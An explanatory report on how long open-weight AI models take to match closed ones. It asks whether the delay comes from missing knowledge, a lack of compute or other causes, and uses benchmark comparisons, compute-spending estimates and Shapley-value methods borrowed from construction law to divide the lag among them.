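# How much of the lag between closed and open AI models is missing knowledge, and how much is waiting for compute?

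## What is replication lag, and what can cause it?

Replication lag is the time between the public release of a closed AI model and the release of an open-weight model that matches its capability. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds), whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind them. Open developers, such as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are organisations that release open-weight models.

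The lag has varied a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-4, a closed model, in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. An open-weight model matched GPT-4 in July 2024, when Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. TIME, reporting on a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, put that delay at about 16 months.

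On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of thought, a step-by-step working, before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam for strong high-school mathematicians, it solved 44.6% of the problems at the first attempt, against 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o, by the figures in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons in the same manner, in January 2025, about four months later. It scored 79.8% on the AIME, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) records. (How long a catch-up took depends on the yardstick: Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, using a composite of several benchmarks, count 8.5 months until a later version of R1 closed the gap.)

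Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference well, because OpenAI kept the details of both models secret. The second model's details may have been easier to guess, or the first delay may have had little to do with secrecy and Meta may have spent that time acquiring chips.

Replication lag is measured from a model's release because outsiders cannot respond to a model they have not seen. It therefore leaves out the leader's head start before release, which can be long. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

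### What training a model takes

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, and after each prediction, software adjusts the model's parameters to make the right token a little more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it continues text rather than following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoner.

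The unit of effort is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 15.6 trillion tokens for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

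which is also the figure that Meta reports. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the International AI Safety Report, as the legal blog Inside Privacy summarises it.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training that works by reward. Nobody has to supply a worked solution: the model produces attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a simple version. For each question the software samples 16 attempts and rewards those with a correct final answer (and those that keep to a set format). It then compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

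advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a relative score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the question provides no training signal. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek's scored 15.6% on the AIME before this training and 77.9% after it.

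The training run that produces the released model comes at the end of a long series of trials. Meta trained small models on compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated it to the full budget. The curve pointed to a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta then built. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final error on a test set of code.

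Experiment compute is the computing power developers use to find out what works before the final training run, and they spend heavily on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The remainder covers experiments, synthetic data generation and models that are never released. A follower who already knew what works could in principle skip much of that. It is unclear whether followers do, since MiniMax's share fits the idea but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and the error bars are wide.

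### What can hold a follower up

Meta's largest pre-training set-up used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 67 uninterrupted days. A developer with a tenth as many chips would need 22 months for the same run, so it would lag even if it had all the necessary knowledge. Compute acquisition means obtaining such hardware, installing it and allocating it to a training run. Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, can prolong this process.

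Funding is a related but separate obstacle. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu, while MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million over twelve-month periods that ended in 2025. With more money, either could have rented more machines, but even a rich company may have to wait for chips it has ordered.

A shortage of data can also cause lag. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on material licensed from third parties, and a follower without such licences has to find or make a substitute. Free text also takes work to prepare. Meta expanded its training corpus from 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to about 15 trillion for Llama 3 by writing its own web-page parser, removing duplicates and training classifiers to pick the better pages.

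Lag can also come from a lack of engineering capacity, meaning the skilled people and good enough systems needed to keep a very large training run going. While training its 405B model, Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips, 54 from software bugs and 35 from network switches and cables. A small team with the same chips might have lost weeks to failures like these.

Replication lag also depends on whether developers choose to build a matching model and release it openly. A company may have everything it needs but prefer to build something else, or it may train a matching model and keep it closed, so the lag continues until another developer releases one. These decisions can change quickly. Epoch AI recounts that Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. Alibaba has released most of its models openly but kept its best ones closed.

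Part of any delay may be training time rather than a missing input. A follower that understood the entire method on release day would still need time for its own training run, for which Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative figure.

A developer trying to replicate a model usually lacks several inputs at once. The binding constraint is the one that would have brought the release forward if it had arrived earlier. If the developer has worked out the method by February but its chips don't arrive until June, learning the method in January would not have made the release any earlier.

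### What there is to find out

The remaining cause is missing knowledge. Knowledge discovery means finding out what the leader knew: that the result is possible, which approach produces it, the exact recipe, and the practical know-how to carry it out. A developer can have one of these four layers and lack the next.

The release of a closed model shows that its results are possible, since anyone can try the product. Before the release, a research director has to weigh the cost of pursuing an idea against the chance that it leads nowhere. The release removes much of that risk. Epoch AI likens the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first ran it in 1954. Within about three months of o1-preview's release, *o1-Coder* (2024), itself an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's model for programming, listed fifteen related projects.

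Part of the approach behind a closed model tends to become public. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer (a neural-network design Google researchers published in 2017), trained to predict the next token and then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other developers already knew all of these techniques.

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent thinking. This ruled out some explanations of how o1 worked but left more than one possible. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1 that appeared three months after the preview, proposed implementing the model's thinking as search, citing the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which explores many moves before it picks one. The method DeepSeek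 published the following month samples whole answers and rewards the correct ones, without such a search.

Closed developers deliberately withhold details of how they build their models, including model size, data mix, reward, learning rate and number of training steps. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omits the architectural details, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety as reasons. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) notes that o1-preview users could see how many tokens the hidden chain of thought contained, but not the tokens themselves. OpenAI showed them a summary instead.

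One case from biology suggests that a follower who knows the general approach but not the detailed recipe can come close to matching the original model. AlphaFold 2 is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew its general design but not the specific architecture, the loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or the training innovations. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, which by Epoch AI's reading of the published charts scored 80.3% on a standard measure of structural accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%.

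Know-how is what a developer still has to learn after getting the recipe. For instance, Meta's engineers found several numerical faults by comparing training error across different ways of splitting the model among chips. A newcomer with only a list of settings would not have known to look there. A closed release reveals almost none of this know-how, and developers acquire it by practice or by hiring people who have it. It differs from engineering capacity because a company may have plenty of engineers but none who has run a job on ten thousand chips.

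A closed release also exposes the model's answers. Others can use these for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI notes that in the original, stricter sense of the term, the weaker model learns from the stronger one's full probability distribution over possible outputs, not just its finished text. Distillation can take little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 4 billion tokens, to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, not far below R1 itself, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved only 28.9%.

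Distillation is hard to place in a list of causes because it can substitute for data, part of the recipe and some of the compute at once. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than ten-fold, and a developer that wants broad reasoning ability probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning. OpenAI named "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that the company wanted to stop rivals from training on the reasoning, but he expected open developers to start replicating some of the results anyway.

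Anyone who wants to lengthen or shorten the lag needs to know which cause is holding followers back. Secrecy delays them only if they lack knowledge, and limits on chips delay them only if they lack compute. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by only four months on average, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. Secrecy and chip limits also interact, because experiments use compute. A developer short of chips takes longer to find the recipe, and one that learns the recipe from a rumour or a rival's outputs can manage with fewer chips.

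## How long have open developers taken to catch up?

The answer depends on which start and end dates are used and what counts as a match between two models. For GPT-4 and o1-preview, one could argue for any of the following figures.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| End of GPT-4's training, about 8 August 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 715 days (23.5 months) |
| Release of GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 497 days (16.3 months) |
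| Release of GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | about 14 months |
| Release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days (4.3 months) |
| Release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 258 days (8.5 months) |
| Release of the full o1, 5 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 days (1.5 months) |

The usual figure of sixteen months for catching up to GPT-4 is measured from its release to the release of Llama 3.1 405B. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, starting from the end of GPT-4's training instead adds seven months. The end date also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up after about 14 months, because its ECI score of 125 was not significantly different, statistically, from GPT-4's 126. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128, so it would count even under a stricter test that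 required a score at least as high as GPT-4's.

It is unclear which version of R1 first matched o1-preview. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite, the January version scored 12.1 points lower than o1-preview, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with its May 2025 update, R1-0528. However, that composite includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions which they admit has many known problems. DeepSeek does better on the ECI, where even the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 136 to o1-preview's 135. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a composite index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and put R1 130 days behind, which suggests that it matched o1-preview. The 8.5-month lag implied by R1-0528 is therefore probably too long.

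The 46-day count is correct, but it is a poor measure of how long the catch-up took, because developers could already see from o1-preview in September what such a model could do.

### Why the averages are so much shorter

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It plotted the best closed score and the best open score over time, then measured the horizontal distance between the two lines across the range of ECI scores that both covered. The period includes GPT-4, which open models took sixteen months to match, or fourteen by Epoch AI's count.

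The two results are compatible because the closed frontier hardly rose after GPT-4. It went from 126 points in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this mostly to OpenAI's priorities, since it built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. An open developer could therefore match GPT-4 more than a year late and still be near the frontier. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been released 33 days earlier. Llama 3.1 405B thus closed a gap of sixteen months with GPT-4 and of about one month with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an average over capability levels includes both long and short gaps.

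People also measure the lag in different ways. Suppose a closed developer releases a model that scores 100 in January and another that scores 120 in December, and an open model released the following January scores 105. The open model took twelve months to beat the first closed model. But the lag is usually measured from when the closed frontier passed the open model's score, which happened in December, so by that measure the open model is one month behind.

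Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open-weight model's parameters became public. For Llama 3.1 405B that gives 71 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. His series starts in that same month, so it may cut the figure short. Customers can use this number to tell how dated the best open model is. The longer figure is the relevant one for explaining what held open developers up, because it covers the whole time between seeing GPT-4 and having something as good.

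### The average for 2026

For 2026 Epoch AI used a different calculation. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark data many times, recomputed the scores each time, and counted the closed model as significantly better only if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the resamples. This lenient rule gives the four-month average. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average to six months.

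Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much this choice matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so under the strict rule it was at least five months behind at release. But the uncertainty range for its score is 148 to 159, so under the lenient rule it may count as level with closed models released well after November 2025.

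A daily average of the lag also includes the time between open releases. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. If open developers released a new best model every two months, and each was three months behind on release, the daily lag would rise from three months to five before each new release and average four.

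Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the gap, four months, is slightly larger than its 2025 estimate, but this is weak evidence that open developers have fallen further behind. The method changed between the two estimates, and four months is well within the 2025 interval.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues claim that the time open developers take to catch up halves with each generation of models. They split the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and settings for the open models that were in use when those models were released.

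Their early scaling era starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4, and its gap closes with Llama 3.1 405B. That took nearly 20 months, counting from 30 November 2022, the publication date in Epoch AI's table. In the reasoning era, R1-0528 closed the gap with o1-preview in 8.5 months. In the current agentic era, developers compete to build models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, after 4.8 months.

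Three data points are few for a trend, and these depend heavily on which models are compared. Cloutier and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their composite, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed it six months later. With that pair, the lag fell by less than a third from the reasoning era to the agentic era. If the original R1 counts as matching o1-preview, the lag rose from 4.3 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 in the agentic era. The lag for the first era is also uncertain, because Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had clearly passed GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ECI six weeks before Llama 3.1 405B appeared.

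A longer series suggests the gap has narrowed since 2024, though not steadily. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the data analyst yaroslavvb (2026) took the 23 open-weight models that set a new open record on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and measured how much earlier a closed model had reached each one's score. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2, the open leader in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind.

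The early part of that series is shaky because the index consists of benchmarks that are hard for the models of 2026, so older models score close together near the bottom and their order is noisy. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scored above every closed model released before o1-preview and o1-mini, which puts it only about three and a half months behind the closed frontier, compared with almost ten months on the index.

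Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) forecast that date about six months ahead by extending the trend on a single index until the gap between open and closed models reached zero. The company cautioned that one benchmark might not give the whole picture. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index he uses, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, while the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

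Raschka's lags at release don't form a clear trend either. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. Some observers expect the lag to grow. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models. It suggested that the gap could reach nine months for Chinese developers as access to chips and to closed models' outputs tightened. Measurements up to early December don't yet support this forecast.

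### Public tests and private ones

All the composites above rely on benchmarks with public questions. Without copying any answers, a developer can train for such a test by using reinforcement learning on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's. The score then rises faster than the model's general ability, so an open model appears to catch up before it has done so in ordinary use. For example, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

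Closed developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks, so this bias shortens the measured lag only if open developers do it more. Comparisons with private tests suggest that they do. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are kept secret. These figures come from about 110 catch-ups, each measured from when a closed model first crossed a score threshold to when an open-weight model crossed the same one. Most benchmarks have a threshold at every 5% of the score. Epoch AI likewise warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its four-month estimate may be too short.

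The private figures have weaknesses that could instead overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, organisers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and this may have raised the scores of closed models. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, which favours closed developers if the organisers test more of their models. Still, these faults would have to be large to account for a twofold difference.

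On both the public and private tests, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. This is hard to reconcile with a lag that halves every era. The narrow gap on the private tests also supports the shorter figure for R1, because training aimed at public tests would not explain it. R1 crossed several thresholds 130 days after o1-preview became the first model to cross them.

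A count like this leaves out every threshold that only closed models have reached, because nobody knows how long those leads will last. If open developers take unusually long to match the newest closed models, the delay will appear in the count only after they have matched them.

### The lag in particular skills

A single average also hides differences between skills. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, and that the best closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its studies on the subject, lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

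AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but on cyber ranges, where the model has to work through a longer series of steps, it was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in sustained work than in short exercises, though this evidence comes from one model and two sets of tests.

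The measured lag depends heavily on the test used. GLM-5.2, for example, was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks. It took six months to pass GPT-5.2 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, and it was about seven months behind on the cyber ranges.

AISI's earlier internal tests had given a lag of six to ten months, so four to seven was an improvement. Barry used different benchmarks, so his later figure doesn't necessarily mean that the lag has grown again. It may also reflect one large step by the closed developers. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Six to seven months before Barry's study is mid-March to mid-April, just before or during those jumps. Until an open-weight model reaches that level, the measured lag grows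 by a day every day, even if open developers are improving quickly.

A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research group Lyptus estimated open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones in the spring of 2026. Lyptus scored models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human, and found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both estimates are right, the longest cyber tasks the best open-weight models could complete were about half as long as those the best closed models could complete.

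### Models that outsiders cannot test

The lag also looks shorter when the comparison leaves out the best closed model. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. When R1 appeared in January 2025, anyone comparing released models would have compared it with o1, although OpenAI already had a considerably better model.

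Cloutier and colleagues doubt that longer safety testing has made the lags of 2026 look artificially short. They point out that even if Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 only 114 days later, about half of the 218 days for GPT-4. Counting the time between training and release still lengthens the lag substantially. On Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5, the first closed model to reach Ergo's level. Adding the 114 days makes the lead 289 days, or nine and a half months.

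## How can a delay with several overlapping causes be divided?

A measured lag gives only the total delay, and a developer usually spends that time on several things at once, such as running experiments while waiting for chips. Dividing the total requires estimating how much earlier the release would have come if one missing input had been available from the start.

Construction lawyers face the same problem when they work out who should pay for a late building. Under the Society of Construction Law's *SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a builder gets extra time only for events that affect the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. A delay to any other task uses up slack without moving the completion date.

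For an AI model, the analyst first establishes when the team had a workable method, when the chips were running, and when the data was ready. The analyst then finds out which tasks ran in parallel and which had to wait for others, and recalculates the release date with one delay removed and everything else unchanged.

The search for a training recipe can overlap with training itself. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives dates for the last stages of the project. The team used 1,024 H100 chips, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. About nine of those days went on post-training, and the team ran each stage of it several times to find good settings. It was therefore still looking for part of the recipe during what an outsider would call the training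 period.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer sets out to match a closed model on the day of its release. Its researchers take 8 months to work out the method. Its chips take 12 months to arrive, and the two efforts run in parallel. Training and testing need both the method and the chips, and take another 4 months. The open model comes out after

max(8, 12) + 4 = 16 months.

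If the developer had known the method on day one, it would still have waited 12 months for its chips, so removing the knowledge delay saves 0 months. If the chips had been there on day one, the developer could have started training in month 8 and released the model in month 12, saving 4 months. With both on day one, it would have needed time only for training and testing, saving 12 months.

The savings from supplying each input separately add up to 4 months, but supplying both would save 12. During the other 8 months, the developer lacked both inputs, so supplying just one would not have helped. American construction law calls this concurrent delay, which CMS's *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in the US* defines as two or more delays at the same time, each of which would hold up the critical path on its own.

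Knowledge's share of the 12 months can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 8 months, depending on which delay we remove first. If we remove the knowledge delay first, we save nothing, so we attribute all 12 months to hardware. If we remove the hardware delay first, we save 4 months, and removing the knowledge delay then saves the other 8. The Society of Construction Law says analysts should enter delays strictly in the order in which they arose, but that doesn't help here because both delays begin on the same day.

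The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a joint venture, averages each cause's share over all possible orders. Knowledge gets (0 + 8)/2 = 4 months and hardware gets (12 + 4)/2 = 8. Here the result is the same as splitting the first 8 months equally, because both inputs were missing, and assigning the next 4 to hardware, because only the chips were missing. *Concurrent Delay Analysis via Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) uses the same averaging to divide the penalties for a late building among everyone involved, including the subcontractors whom earlier methods usually ignored.

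These problems don't arise if the tasks run one after the other. Suppose the developer cannot order chips until it knows the method, because the method determines what kind it needs and how many. The release then takes 8 + 12 + 4 = 24 months. Removing the knowledge delay saves 8 months and removing the hardware delay saves 12, regardless of which is removed first, so the shares can be added.

Many real projects probably fall between these two. A developer may need only 2 months of research before it is confident enough to order chips, then continue the research while it waits for them.

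| Schedule | Release | Saved without the knowledge delay | Saved without the hardware delay | Saved without both | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel | month 16 | 0 | 4 | 12 | knowledge 4, hardware 8 |
| Chips ordered after 2 months of research | month 18 | 2 | 6 | 14 | knowledge 5, hardware 9 |
| Chips ordered after all the research | month 24 | 8 | 12 | 20 | knowledge 8, hardware 12 |

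The research takes 8 months in every row and the chips take 12. The shares change only because the order of work changes, so the analyst needs to know which tasks waited for which, as well as how long each one took.

The Shapley share divides up a past delay by convention and doesn't predict the effect of any action. In the parallel schedule, knowledge's share is 4 months, but the open model would have come out no sooner if the leader had published its method on day one. The savings are a better measure of whether secrecy or chip controls work. In the same schedule, getting the chips 4 months sooner saves 4 months, but getting them even earlier saves no more, because the release then has to wait for the research.

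The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose the 12 months of hardware delay consist of 6 months raising money and then 6 months waiting for delivery. If we count those as two causes, the share for missing knowledge falls from 4 months to 3⅓, although nothing about the project has changed.

The division also depends on what each delay is compared with. The example reduces a removed delay to zero, but nobody can install ten thousand chips in a day. *Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa, 2024) describes a Shapley rule that compares each task's actual duration with its planned one. If a well-run purchase would have taken 5 months, the avoidable part of the lag is 7 months, and the shares become 1.5 months for knowledge and 5.5 for hardware.

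Research rarely has a reliable planned duration, and for such cases Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues use a range of likely durations. In one example, two parallel tasks each take 7 units of time and make the project 1 unit late. Each task takes 5 units on average, so a rule based on averages splits the blame equally. But one task could have taken from 0 to 10 units and the other from 2 to 8. The task with the narrower range gets about 0.68 of the blame, because a duration of 7 was more unusual for it. Similarly, an eight-month search for an AI method gets less of the blame if such searches often take a year.

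### Finding the recipe takes compute too

Knowledge depends on hardware, because researchers find out what works largely by training models, and they need chips to do that. The example so far leaves out this dependence by treating the two as separate inputs.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The spending total comes from figures that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which brings research compute in 2024 to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion.

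It then had to estimate the final runs from outside. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges put the cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The exact share is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to say that final runs took a minority of the money.

For MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the totals come from stock-market filings. MiniMax's share for final runs is relatively high, at 22.6%, largely because of Hailuo 02, a video model that accounts for about 40% of its estimated spending on those runs. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's 12.3%. The 12.2% is a lower bound, because the total still includes MiniMax's spending on video research.

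These figures are also shares of spending, not of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Some of the money not spent on final runs went to synthetic data and unreleased models, which isn't quite the same as spending it on finding things out.

Two open developers have let researchers directly measure the split in compute between development and final training runs. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the chip-hours behind Olmo 3. Excluding synthetic data generation, development (trial runs, failed runs and tests of single changes) took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million hours, or 82.2%. Its share was lowest in pre-training, at 68.5%. It was above 91% in every stage of post-training, partly because the final runs there are short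 and the team tried many candidates.

Experiments seem to have taken a smaller share of compute in earlier models. Morrison previously put development at about half of the total for a set of models built mainly by pre-training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that developers' total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. One of its sources was OPT-175B, whose developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. If the difference between the generations is real, a follower short of chips would find it relatively harder to work out a reasoning recipe than a pre-training one, although reasoning experiments can be small in absolute terms.

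The number of experiments a team needs also depends on how much it already knows. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) studied Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai that holds a conversation in real time. Kyutai gave them logs of 3,534 training runs on the novel parts, and overall figures for the more standard language model underneath. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for the language model, and about 40 times for the main speech model, which had few precedents.

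This is only one project, and its two parts differ in more than novelty, but it gives some idea of how much compute a team saves by knowing the approach. It also suggests that even a team on familiar ground uses several times as much compute on other work as on the final run. Not all of that other work is discovery. Kyutai used about 11% of the compute on safety analyses and ablations (runs that leave out one ingredient to check that it matters), partly to support its published paper. It used almost 14% on debugging and failed runs.

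This changes how the lag in the parallel schedule is divided. Suppose the researchers spent 6 of their 8 months waiting for experiments to finish on a small cluster, and the new chips would have cut those 6 months to 2. With the chips there from the start, the method would have been ready in month 4 and the model released in month 8. Removing the hardware delay now saves 8 months instead of 4. Knowledge's share is at most 4 months, and its Shapley share falls from 4 months to 2. The dates alone would not show that a shortage of chips caused half of the eight months of research.

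### Can researchers replace experiments?

A developer with few chips might compensate with better researchers, who choose their experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for less of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually limits the research however many people work on it.

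Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period relative to wages, so they could look at how far the companies shifted towards it:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

This gave σ = 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. But the equation counts raw compute, and a developer whose best model takes ten times as much compute as the last one may need experiments ten times as large. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments at close to the frontier's scale, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra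 experiments.

The answer depends almost entirely on which equation is used, and the data can't show which one is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and its staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold between complements and substitutes.

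The weakest number is the estimate of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The one-third figure also fits badly with Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending. Of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute, about $500 million went to final training runs, so the rest was about nine times as large as the final runs rather than a third as large.

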